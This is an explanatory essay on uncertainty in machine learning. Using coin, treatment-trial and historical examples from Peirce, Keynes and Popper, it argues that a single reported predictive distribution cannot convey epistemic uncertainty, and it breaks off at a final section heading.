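# Why a learner that reports one predictive distribution cannot express epistemic uncertainty

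## Two coins with the same probability of heads

In machine learning, a learner is a program that fits a rule to past cases and applies it to new ones. Many learners answer with a *predictive distribution*, which gives a probability for each possible outcome of a case, with the probabilities adding up to one. For an X-ray, the answer might be 0.9 for "no fracture" and 0.1 for "fracture". These probabilities measure how likely each outcome is, but not how well founded the probabilities themselves are, a question philosophers and statisticians were debating long before learning programs existed. In *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) argue that a learner has zero epistemic uncertainty if it commits to a single hypothesis and reports the one predictive distribution that follows from it. By this they mean that the learner has no uncertainty about whether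 its probabilities are the right ones. It can still be wrong, but it behaves as if its probabilities were exact, whatever evidence supports them.

Two coins each have an unknown bias, the long-run rate at which the coin lands heads. Nobody has ever tossed the first, the *untested coin*. Somebody has tossed the second, the *tested coin*, a hundred times and got 50 heads and 50 tails. Before the first toss of either coin, every bias between 0 and 1 is treated as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 1/2 for both coins. For the untested coin, this is because nothing favours heads over tails, while the figure for the tested coin is based on a hundred observations.

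The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a similar pair, but with a coin known to be fair instead of the tested one. It uses the pair to distinguish the balance of evidence (which way it points) from the weight of evidence (how much there is). The evidence about both coins is balanced, but only the tested coin's probability of 1/2 has any weight of evidence behind it.

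*Conditioning* on evidence E updates probabilities by discarding every possibility in which E did not happen and rescaling the rest so that they again add up to one. The new probability of X is p(X and E) divided by p(E). Suppose the untested coin now lands heads once. A coin with bias θ lands heads with probability θ, so conditioning multiplies the weight of each bias θ by θ, before rescaling. Biases near 1 gain weight, and biases near 0 lose almost all of theirs. The new probability of heads is the average bias under the new weights, ∫θ² dθ / ∫θ dθ = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

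After s heads and f tails, the probability of another head is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). For the tested coin that is 51/102, or 1/2. One further head raises it to 52/103, about 0.505, a shift of half a percentage point, compared with 17 points for the untested coin. The central 95 per cent interval for the coin's bias runs from 0.025 to 0.975 for the untested coin and from roughly 0.40 to 0.60 for the tested one. A learner that reports only the probability of heads on the next toss gives 1/2 for both coins, so its report doesn't show these differences.

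### Where a classifier's probabilities come from

Most learning programs learn from labelled examples, without starting from a prior over coin biases. *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), uses the example of telling electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector's sensors. A simulator produces many examples, each with sensor readings and a label, 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. A neural network, a formula with many adjustable parameters, turns the readings into a number. A loss function scores that number against the label, and training repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over the examples.

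What the network's output means depends on the loss used to train it. Cross-entropy, a common loss for classification, equals −log g when the network gave probability g to the correct label. Suppose a share p of all cases with the same readings are protons. If the network gives protons probability g in those cases, its average loss is −[p log g + (1 − p) log(1 − g)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives p/g = (1 − p)/(1 − g), so the average loss is lowest when g equals the true proportion p. This is why one may read the output as a probability.

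A real network learns from finitely many examples, so it only approximates p. Its probabilities also depend on the mix of labels in the training set. If it was trained on equal numbers of electrons and protons, its probabilities will be wrong wherever protons are rare. The loss doesn't train the network to report how far g is likely to be from p. A network can therefore give 0.5 to readings that occurred thousands of times in training, half the time from protons, as with the tested coin. It can also give 0.5 to readings unlike anything in the training set, as with the untested coin.

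### Chance and missing knowledge

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a flipped coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both answers but can look up only the second, which is head.

Uncertainty about the flip is *aleatoric*, meaning it would remain even if one knew the true outcome probabilities. Uncertainty about the word is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, here mainly about which outcome probabilities are correct. "Kichwa" is an extreme case, because the correct probabilities are 1 for head and 0 for tail, and someone who doesn't know Swahili doesn't know which outcome has probability 1. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, likewise treats epistemic uncertainty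 as absent when the outcome probabilities for a case are known exactly, even if several outcomes are still possible. The untested coin has both kinds of uncertainty, since its bias is unknown and the toss would stay uncertain for nearly any bias. Almost all the remaining uncertainty about the tested coin is aleatoric.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could arguably predict its landing better than chance, and what had looked like randomness would then be missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a machine-learning example in which two classes overlap on one measurement but can be separated once the learner gets a second. They conclude that the distinction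 depends on the setting. For the two coins, we assume that each toss depends only on the coin's bias and that nobody measures how the coin is thrown.

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty differently, as the part that more data would remove. The two definitions agree for the coins, because enough tosses reveal the bias. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small construction to prove that they can disagree in other cases. All training cases belong to group 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The question concerns group 1, where every label equals one hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Uncertainty about this bit is a lack of knowledge, yet a million more cases from group 0 would not reduce it, while a single case from group 1 would remove it. A defender of the usual definition can reply that *some* data would help. Young answers that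 reducibility then depends on which data one may collect, so it is not a property of the uncertainty alone. Defining epistemic uncertainty as missing knowledge avoids this problem.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that researchers also use the word "epistemic" for several mathematically different quantities. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) gives the example of a learner that has ruled out every bias except 0 and 1. One common measure of epistemic uncertainty is based on how much the remaining candidates disagree, and it is at its maximum here. Another is based on how many candidates remain, and it is close to zero. The person guessing at "kichwa" is in the same position, so counting candidates would assign almost no epistemic uncertainty to the example used to introduce the idea. Both measures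 require several candidate distributions, and a single predictive distribution supplies only one.

### When the difference matters for action

The difference between the two coins does not matter for a single bet that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. The bet is worth 1/2 with either coin, so a person who maximises expected winnings has no reason to care which one is used. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant when the agent must decide at once. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them by conditioning, often use this point to defend a purely probabilistic approach.

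The difference between the coins matters once the learner can do something besides answer. Suppose it wins a prize of 1 for calling the toss correctly, and can first pay someone who knows the bias to reveal it. Without help, it wins half the time with either coin. With help, it calls the likelier side and, averaged over the possible biases, wins 75 per cent of the time with the untested coin and about 54 per cent with the tested one. The advice is therefore worth up to 0.25 for the untested coin and about 0.04 for the tested coin, a difference that can't be worked out from the probability of heads, which is 1/2 for both. A chatbot that can ask its user a follow-up question, a case ICLR Blogposts discusses at length, faces a similar choice, as does a system that picks which new examples to send to human experts for labelling.

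Abstention is a weaker reason to represent epistemic uncertainty than it seems. If abstaining carries a fixed penalty, the learner only needs to compare that penalty with its probability of being wrong, which is the same for both coins. The source of the uncertainty matters when it affects what should happen after the learner abstains. For example, tossing the coin a hundred times is useful if it is untested but mostly a waste of time if it has already been tested.

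The clearest numbers come from repeated choices, such as assigning patients one at a time to treatments with unknown success rates. Each assignment treats a patient and also provides information about the treatment, and these two aims can conflict. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) reviews a method that gives every treatment an index and picks the treatment with the highest one. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains such indices by comparing an uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. A treatment with an index of 0.81 is as attractive as one known to succeed 81 per cent of the time. The index values below, from Villar and colleagues, assume a uniform prior, and the probability of success for the next patient is 1/2 in every row.

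| Results so far | Index, 80 patients left | Index, 40 patients left | Index, 1 patient left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8558 | 0.8107 | 0.5000 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.7689 | 0.7239 | 0.5000 |
| 3 successes, 3 failures | 0.6812 | 0.6447 | 0.5000 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.6380 | 0.6075 | 0.5000 |

An untried treatment is worth far more than its even odds of success, because doctors can keep using it if it works well and drop it if it doesn't. This extra value shrinks as results come in, and it disappears for the last patient because no one is left to benefit from what the doctors learn. It can outweigh a lower probability of success. With 80 patients left, a treatment with one success and two failures has an index of 0.6552 and beats a treatment with five of each, although its probability of success is only 2/5, compared with 1/2. With 40 patients left, the treatment with five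 of each has the higher index, 0.6075 against 0.6067. Computing these indices requires the counts of successes and failures, and the next patient's probability of success does not determine those counts.

### What could settle the claim

Shaker and Hüllermeier sort learners by how they represent uncertainty. A *probabilistic agent* commits to one hypothesis and reports one predictive distribution. A *Bayesian agent* holds a probability distribution over hypotheses and updates it on data. A *Levi agent* holds a set of probability distributions. It is named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued that such sets are a reasonable basis for decisions. Only the probabilistic agent has zero epistemic uncertainty by construction.

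Whether that conclusion holds is partly a question of logic. One can check whether it follows from the definitions and what else it assumes, for instance that the learner reports on one outcome at a time. No experiment can overturn a logical result, but the result doesn't show that the missing information matters in practice. Thought experiments like the two coins, and laboratory studies in which people bet on known and unknown odds, can help show whether people treat well-founded and poorly founded probabilities differently, but not whether a learner should. Theorems can establish how much information about epistemic uncertainty a joint distribution over many outcomes preserves, or whether any scoring rule gives a learner its best score for reporting that uncertainty honestly.

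Experiments with learning systems come closer to practice, but their data sets don't record how uncertain a learner should have been. Shaker and Hüllermeier therefore test uncertainty scores indirectly, by letting a learner refuse the cases it is least certain about and checking whether accuracy on the rest improves. An improvement shows that the score is useful for choosing which cases to refuse, but not that it isolates epistemic uncertainty. Measurements of language models, which predict the next piece of a text, can address the narrower question of whether a system that outputs one distribution also holds usable information about how reliable that distribution is, either inside the network or in its answers to further questions.

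## The argument and its premises

The claim that a probabilistic agent has zero epistemic uncertainty depends on what a learner keeps after training. A *hypothesis*, written h, is a rule that assigns a predictive distribution h(x) to each case x. The *hypothesis space* contains every rule the learner could adopt. For a coin, it contains one hypothesis for each bias between 0 and 1, and for a neural network, one for each setting of the parameters.

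### Three kinds of learner

A probabilistic agent keeps a single hypothesis, ĥ, usually the one that best fits the training data. For a case x with K possible outcomes, it predicts

q = ĥ(x) = (q₁, …, q_K),

where q₁ is the probability of the first outcome, q₂ that of the second, and so on. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe this as common practice in machine learning.

A Bayesian agent keeps every hypothesis and gives each one a probability, which it updates by conditioning on the data. Since each hypothesis makes its own prediction for x, the agent's belief about x is a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over predictive distributions. If the agent needs a single predictive distribution, it can take the mean, weighting each hypothesis by its probability P:

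q = ∫ h(x) dP(h).

Statisticians call this step *model averaging*. The 1/2 for the untested coin came from averaging all biases from 0 to 1.

A Levi agent keeps a set Q′ of probability distributions over hypotheses and applies model averaging to each of them. Its belief about x is the resulting set of predictive distributions, called a *credal set*:

Q = { ∫ h(x) dP(h) : P ∈ Q′ }.

Suppose the agent starts from a family of priors for the coins, each carrying as much weight as two imaginary tosses, divided between heads and tails in some proportion. (The uniform prior is the member with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail.) The probability of heads then ranges from 0 to 1 for the untested coin, but only from 50/102 to 52/102, or about 0.49 to 0.51, for the tested coin, because a hundred real tosses outweigh two imaginary ones.

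Committing to one hypothesis and averaging over many can give very different predictions. Suppose the untested coin lands heads once. The bias that best fits this result is 1, so a probabilistic agent that keeps the best-fitting hypothesis predicts heads with certainty. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 2/3. Its uncertainty about the bias has moved the prediction towards 1/2, but nobody could tell by how much from the figure 2/3 alone.

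### Zero by definition

Shaker and Hüllermeier measure the uncertainty in a single predictive distribution q by its entropy, S(q) = −Σ q_k log₂ q_k. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. They count all of a probabilistic agent's entropy as aleatoric and set its epistemic uncertainty to 0, because the agent treats q as the exact outcome probabilities, and somebody who knew those probabilities would face only the uncertainty due to chance. They write that the agent "pretends full certainty" about which hypothesis is right.

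One argument that the learner has zero epistemic uncertainty rests on a definition. If epistemic uncertainty is the spread over candidate distributions, a learner with one candidate has none, because the variance of a single value is 0 and so is the logarithm of the number of candidates, log 1. This argument is valid, but it describes only the form of the learner's belief.

Version space learning, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss, has the opposite form. Every hypothesis assigns each case one outcome with certainty. The learner discards any hypothesis that gets a training example wrong and predicts the set of outcomes that the remaining hypotheses allow. All of its uncertainty is epistemic. Its aleatoric uncertainty is zero by construction, which doesn't show that the world it describes contains no chance events. By the same reasoning, a probabilistic agent's zero epistemic uncertainty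 is no evidence that its probabilities are right.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive a similar zero from a scoring exercise. They draw imaginary outcomes from the learner's own predictions and use the logarithmic loss to score the true outcome probabilities against them. The expected loss splits into three parts:

- the average entropy of the hypotheses' predictions, which they treat as aleatoric uncertainty
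- the spread of those predictions around their mean, which they treat as epistemic uncertainty
- the gap between that mean and the true probabilities, which they call the bias of the learner.

With only one hypothesis, the spread is zero, so any error is in the gap, which nobody can compute without knowing the true probabilities. For example, the probabilistic agent that saw one head now predicts heads with certainty, and its entropy and spread are both 0. If the coin is fair, the whole loss comes from a gap of 1 bit, which the agent cannot compute.

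Researchers disagree about whether to count this gap as epistemic uncertainty. According to Alamri and colleagues, *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) counts it because a better model could reduce it. On that view, the probabilistic agent's epistemic uncertainty is not zero, and a method that measures only spread misses part of it. Alamri and colleagues prefer to treat the gap as an outside check on the learner. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is zero only if one measures it by the learner's beliefs and leaves out the learner's distance from the truth.

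Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the predictions of an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, disagree. But the networks can agree on a prediction even when the evidence allows many values of the hidden quantity, such as a coin's bias. Suppose every network has been trained on thousands of different coins to predict the next toss from the earlier ones. With ideal training, each answers 1/2 for a coin with no earlier tosses, so their disagreement is zero although the bias is completely unknown. Young proves more generally that if training drives every network to the correct averaged prediction, the disagreement vanishes while the uncertainty about the hidden quantity remains.

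### Zero recoverable from the report

A separate argument applies to any learner that outputs one predictive distribution, including a Bayesian agent that holds a second-order distribution and reports only its mean. Many second-order distributions have the same mean, so one cannot tell from the mean which of them the learner holds.

The two coins are enough to prove this. If θ is a coin's bias, we can measure its spread by the variance, which is the average of θ² minus the square of the average of θ. The average of θ² is the probability of two heads in a row. For the untested coin, the probability of a first head is 1/2 and the probability of a second, given the first, is 2/3, so the average of θ² is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The variance is then 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, or about 0.083. For the tested coin, the probability of two further heads is 1/2 × 52/103 = 26/103, and the variance is 26/103 − 1/4 =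 1/412, or about 0.0024.

No function can turn the reported distribution into the variance. The report is (1/2, 1/2) for both coins, so the function would have to return both 1/12 and 1/412 for the same input. The same proof rules out recovering any other measure that differs between the coins. The report's entropy, its largest probability and any other transformation of it are the same for both coins, so they cannot distinguish them.

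The coins are two of many states of knowledge that lead to a report of 1/2:

| State of knowledge | Belief about the outcome probability | Report | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | Certainly 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tested coin | Close to 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.0024 |
| Untested coin | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 0.083 |
| "Kichwa", for someone who knows no Swahili | Either 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 |

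Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare the first and third rows and write that model averaging has "averaged out" the epistemic uncertainty. They also cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who distinguished not knowing the chances of some events from knowing that the chances are equal. Alamri and colleagues compare the third and fourth rows. These two beliefs distribute their weight differently but have the same mean, so measuring total uncertainty by the entropy of the mean gives the same value for both.

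The mean m of a second-order distribution still carries some information about its variance. A bias θ lies between 0 and 1, so θ² is never larger than θ, and the variance is therefore at most m(1 − m). At m = 1/2 the variance can be as high as 0.25, but at m = 0.99 it can be at most 0.0099. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior also needs at least 98 tosses before it can report 0.99, so we can infer something about its evidence from a confident report. We cannot infer this for a probabilistic agent, which may report 1 after a single toss.

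If the prior is known, also reporting the number of tosses can restore the lost information. After n tosses from a uniform prior, the variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 3), so a user can calculate a variance of 1/412 from the report "1/2, from 100 tosses". The lost-information argument therefore applies to a predictive distribution for one outcome, reported on its own. It does not apply to a learner that reports a joint distribution over two tosses, since the probability of two heads is 1/3 for one coin and about 0.25 for the other.

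### Having, representing and reporting uncertainty

"Express" can refer to different stages of a learner's work. A learner *has* epistemic uncertainty, in the ordinary sense, if its evidence leaves open which outcome probabilities are correct. It *represents* that uncertainty if its internal state varies with how much the evidence leaves open. It *reports* the uncertainty if its user can tell from the output how much the evidence leaves open.

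Shaker and Hüllermeier's account of learning requires the distinction. They point out that the hypothesis a learner picks from limited data will normally differ from the best one available, so uncertainty about the best hypothesis remains. Later they set a probabilistic agent's epistemic uncertainty to 0. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the uncertainty that remains given the data and the second is about the uncertainty that the agent represents. An agent trained on ten X-rays has a great deal of epistemic uncertainty in the ordinary sense, but its chosen hypothesis does not represent that uncertainty.

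A Bayesian agent that reports only the mean, by contrast, represents its uncertainty but leaves it out of the output. This can be sensible, since a single bet on heads requires only the mean. The software package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) has one stage that represents uncertainty and separate stages that measure it or use it to make a decision. Replacing a second-order distribution with its mean belongs to the decision stage, so the loss of information is a choice about the output that the program can postpone or avoid.

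Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote an example from Kull and Flach in which a weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or have a best estimate of 20 per cent that is very uncertain for lack of data. A listener who hears only the percentages cannot tell which one to rely on, even though the forecaster could easily tell them.

Something similar can be true of a neural network that outputs a single predictive distribution. Before the network produces its probabilities, it turns the case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the features it has found. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) use embeddings to construct a credal set from one trained network. They compare the embedding of a new case with those of the training cases and give each training case a weight between 0 and 1, depending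 on how close it is. The weights for each label add up to the evidence for that label. The total, e, corresponds to the number of tosses.

The credal set then contains every distribution that explains this nearby evidence at least α times as well as the best-fitting one, where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. These are the distributions within log(1/α)/e of the best fit in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose α is 0.15 and the evidence is evenly split between two labels. With e = 100, the probability of the first label ranges from about 0.40 to 0.60. With e = 2, it ranges from about 0.04 to 0.96. The best fit is 1/2 in both cases, so a program that reported only the best fit would hide this difference.

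This example shows that a system can retain information about the weight of evidence even if its usual output omits it. It does not show that the network represents its own ignorance. The method also needs the stored embeddings of the training cases and a human-written rule that turns distances into evidence. The term "probabilistic agent", in Shaker and Hüllermeier's sense, thus describes how somebody uses a network, and the same network can form part of a Levi agent if used differently.

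### Whether there is a true distribution to be unsure about

Uncertainty about "which outcome probabilities are correct" presupposes that some are correct. Hofman and colleagues mark this as an assumption when they describe a learner's prediction as approximating the "(assumed) true conditional probability", usually written p(y | x). They define aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew that distribution.

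The assumption seems harmless for the coins because each coin has a bias, but less so for an X-ray. The true probability of a fracture might be the share of fractures among all patients whose X-rays look the same. If "the same" means identical in every pixel, probably no two patients match, and the share is either 0 or 1. If it means alike in a few features, the share may be 0.3 under one choice of features and 0.6 under another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge a similar difficulty in a footnote, where they say it is unclear what a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow means.

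In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber and colleagues (2023) define aleatoric uncertainty using an assumed probability model for inputs and outcomes. That model is separate from any particular learning program, so the definition does not change when somebody trains a different network. They also compare the dispute over which uncertainty is reducible to the one between frequentists, who identify probabilities with long-run frequencies, and Bayesians. They argue that both disputes depend largely on what one counts as knowledge.

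Subjectivists reject the assumption. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning arguments, defends their view that a probability is always somebody's rational degree of belief, even when the uncertainty is about a chance event. It draws on the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that probabilities exist only in the mind. On this view, the 1/2 for "kichwa" is already a measure of ignorance, so it would be odd to say that an agent who gives this answer has no epistemic uncertainty.

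The example exposes a weakness in how Shaker and Hüllermeier label a probabilistic agent's uncertainty. If an agent answers 1/2 for "kichwa", its answer has an entropy of 1 bit, and their rule counts the whole bit as aleatoric. Yet the word has one meaning, so none of the uncertainty comes from chance. A defender can reply that the rule describes the agent's position, as if someone had drawn the word's meaning in a lottery with known odds. This reply works, but it narrows the conclusion. "Zero epistemic uncertainty" then means only that the agent has no doubt about its distribution, and the agent may still know very little about the world.

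A strict subjectivist also objects that if a probability is just my own degree of belief, it has no correct value to miss, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether I am unsure about it. But we can still describe the difference between the coins without mentioning true probabilities. Someone who believes 1/2 about both coins will change that belief much more after a head from the untested coin than after one from the tested coin, whether or not biases are real. De Finetti showed that a person who ignores the order of tosses must have beliefs that work mathematically like beliefs about an unknown bias. The lost-information argument therefore doesn't require a true distribution, while the definitional argument requires some account of what the candidate distributions are candidates for.

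### The dispute over two kinds of uncertainty

Several critics think the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is itself the problem. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use these two words for too many separate quantities: how uncertain a learner is, how much of that uncertainty more data would remove, how well the learner predicts, and how variable the data are. For example, a learner can be confident and wrong, or very uncertain about data that hardly vary.

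Their replacement starts with a decision and a loss, and defines a learner's uncertainty as the loss it expects from the action it considers best. The *reducible* part is how much this expected loss would fall, on average, if the learner received unlimited new data. The definition covers any method that turns data into a predictive distribution, and the reducible part can be above zero even for a learner that never represents more than one hypothesis.

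In the coin example, let the loss be the squared difference between the reported probability of heads and the result, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A learner that reports 1/2 expects a loss of 1/4 for either coin. After endless tosses it would know the bias θ and expect a loss of θ(1 − θ). Averaged over the biases that were possible for the untested coin, this loss is 1/6, so new data would reduce the expected loss by 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. For the tested coin, the reduction is 1/412. These reductions equal the two variances found earlier, which a learner can now have without storing them anywhere.

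This definition contradicts the result of zero but agrees with the lost-information argument. Calculating the reducible part requires knowing how the learner would update and what data it would receive, and its report of 1/2 contains neither. The definition also assigns zero reducible uncertainty to a program that answers 1/2 whatever the data, because no amount of data would change its expected loss, even though the program has learned nothing about the coin. Reducible uncertainty is useful for deciding which data to collect, but it does not always measure how little the learner knows.

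Other critics point to cases that fit neither category. A post in ICLR Blogposts considers a linear model, which can only learn straight-line relationships, fitted to data with a curved relationship. Some error will remain even with unlimited data. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty as what the best model of the chosen type cannot remove count that error as aleatoric. Those who define it as the variability of the outcome itself do not, because a more flexible model would remove the error. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise notes that a richer model may find structure in what a simpler one treated as noise. In *Position*, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando argue that even a clear division into two would be incomplete, and they add uncertainty about the domain as a third source.

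Young's objection is the most precise. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove often measure it by how much knowing the hidden quantity would improve predictions of the outcome. Young uses the hidden-bit example to prove that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure. Under the measure, all the uncertainty about the bit is epistemic, even though more training data would remove none of it.

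Young gives another example in which data create epistemic uncertainty. The hidden quantity and the outcome are two independent fair coin flips. Knowing the hidden flip would not help predict the outcome, so the measure of epistemic uncertainty is zero. A sensor then reveals whether the two flips match. The outcome is just as uncertain as before, but anyone who learned the hidden flip could now work it out, so the measure rises to its maximum.

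Defenders of the distinction can accept most of these examples, since Hüllermeier and Waegeman already make it relative to a setting that fixes the possible inputs and outcomes, the hypothesis space and the process that generates the data. According to a brief summary by Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues argued in 2026 that the distinction is sound and that the difficulties come from the mathematical frameworks now in use. Alamri and colleagues themselves think that many apparent conflicts between measures come from different choices of loss, and that the measures can all be legitimate for their own purposes.

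Fixing the setting is a convincing defence for the coins, where everyone agrees on the hypotheses, but a weaker one for a large neural network trained on images or text. Duarte and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers usually have little insight into the process that generated their data, and so tend to locate epistemic uncertainty in the network's parameters. Fixing the setting in that way makes the term precise but leaves out doubts about whether the network is the right kind of model. A Bayesian agent has the same problem, because it represents uncertainty among the hypotheses in its space but not about whether the space contains a good one.

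Most of this dispute does not affect the lost-information argument, because the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" do not appear in its proof. The proof requires only two states of knowledge that differ in some way that matters and produce the same report. The critics' examples do weaken the other half of Shaker and Hüllermeier's account, the claim that the uncertainty a probabilistic agent reports is purely aleatoric. In practice, the entropy of the reported distribution can combine chance, ignorance and the effects of a poor choice of model.

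Recent statements of the argument do not always keep its parts separate. Löhr and colleagues write that committing to one estimate treats it as the truth, and that because one probability distribution cannot express the learner's uncertainty about its predictions, "a second-order formalism is required". The premise is correct for a distribution over a single outcome, but the conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows that the user needs some additional information but does not determine its form. For the coins, a count of tosses would be enough, given the prior, and so would a joint distribution over two tosses. Hofman and colleagues make the more cautious claim that a distribution or set of predictors allows a learner to represent its uncertainty about the right model, which is true whether or not other representations could also do this.

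## Thought experiments and experiments on human choice

In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that a proper statement of belief takes two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. He imagined a bag of black and white beans from which someone repeatedly draws a bean, notes its colour and puts it back. If two draws give one bean of each colour, the next bean seems equally likely to be black or white. It also seems so if a thousand draws give about five hundred of each, but only then could a gambler make a long series of bets at even odds without much fear of having misjudged the odds.

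Peirce also attacked using a probability of 1/2 to represent complete ignorance. For example, nobody knows the hair colour of the inhabitants of Saturn. If ignorance means 1/2, the probability that this colour lies in one patch of a colour chart is 1/2, and so is the probability that it lies in a separate patch. A larger patch containing both should then have a probability of at least 1, but the same rule gives it 1/2. A Bayesian can avoid the contradiction by choosing one prior for the whole chart, but ignorance alone does not determine which one.

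The choice of prior matters even when two priors give the same probability of heads on the first toss. Instead of a uniform prior over biases, Peirce considered treating every *sequence* of results as equally likely. The probability of heads on the first toss is still 1/2. But two of the eight possible sequences of three tosses begin with two heads, and only one of those two ends with a third, so the probability of heads is still 1/2 after two heads in a row, and would be 1/2 even after a million. Someone who describes ignorance this way makes the same predictions as someone certain that the coin is fair, and never learns from the tosses.

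### The weight of arguments

The term "weight" comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who discussed the weight of arguments in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He wrote that new relevant evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. His example was a pair of urns, one known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls and the other holding them in unknown proportions. The urns differ in weight in the same way as a fair coin and the untested coin.

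Keynes denied that weight is a kind of probability. He argued that a probability only measures how strongly some given evidence supports a conclusion. It can therefore be correct even when the evidence is slight, and a probability based on more evidence is no more likely to be correct. He also distinguished weight from the spread of a quantity's possible values, which usually shrinks as evidence accumulates but doesn't have to.

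Suppose a learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias. After nine heads in a row, the variance of its posterior is about 0.0069. A tail on the tenth toss raises the variance to about 0.0107, even though the learner now has more evidence. The variance therefore measures how uncertain the learner still is about the bias, which is not quite the same as how much evidence it has.

Keynes was unsure whether weight had "much practical significance". He found it hard to think of a clear example in which it should affect a choice, and he saw no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The value of advice about the two coins and the indices for choosing between medical treatments provide both, at least where someone can write down a prior and a payoff. Collecting more evidence is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement in later choices is greater than the payoff given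 up to collect it.

Keynes's claim that relevant evidence always adds weight faces counterexamples. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, describes an urn with 90 red tickets and 10 blue ones. At first, the probability of drawing a blue ticket is 0.1. Then you learn that the ticket will be drawn from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. This evidence is relevant, but it replaces an exact probability with a wide range. Peden also reports a poker example from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, in which a player starts with an exact probability that an opponent holds a certain hand, then loses that precision after watching the opponent's face and remembering past bluffs.

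Peden responds by defending a measure proposed by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who represented probabilities as intervals. The weight is 1 minus the width of the interval, so in the ticket example it falls from 1 to 0.2. This fits the sense that the situation has become less clear, but it departs from Keynes's idea that weight measures the quantity of relevant evidence. The two ideas are useful for different purposes. A doctor deciding whether to order another test may care more about how vague the probability still is than about how much evidence is already in the patient's file.

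### Popper's paradox of ideal evidence

In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper used the problem to attack subjective probability. He considered the statement that a particular future toss of a penny will land heads. Before any tosses, a subjectivist may give this statement a probability of 1/2. If a report then arrives that a million tosses gave 500,000 heads, plus or minus 20, the probability is still 1/2. By the usual definition, evidence that leaves a statement's probability unchanged is irrelevant to it, so the million tosses seem to have no bearing on what one should believe about the next.

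Popper thought that subjectivists could not solve the problem by adding a second measure, such as reliability or weight. He said they assumed that degrees of rational belief lie on a single scale, like temperatures, and that they would have to abandon this assumption to add another measure. He instead treated the tosses as evidence for a different statement, the hypothesis that the penny's objective probability of heads is 1/2.

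Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, reports that the statistician Jimmie Savage answered Popper in a letter of March 1958. Savage saw nothing startling in assigning the same probability to a toss in very different circumstances. He pointed out that the circumstances still differ, as with the tested and untested coins, in the probability of two heads in a row. The million tosses put that probability at 1/4, provided one can rule out a tendency for heads and tails to alternate, which Popper's summary of the tosses would not reveal. Popper's reply did not address the point, and he reprinted the paradox essentially unchanged in 1959.

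Stigler argues that Popper misunderstood his opponents. Popper looked only at the mean of a Bayesian's second-order distribution and overlooked that a million tosses concentrate the distribution tightly around 1/2.

The paradox therefore fails as a criticism of Savage, but it does apply to a learner that keeps only its probability for the next toss. Stigler illustrates the limits of single tosses with a jar of coins. In one version every coin is fair, and in another the coins are biased in different directions, with an average probability of heads of 1/2. Someone who draws a new coin for every toss cannot tell the two versions apart, because the difference appears only when the same coin is tossed repeatedly.

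### Three tennis matches

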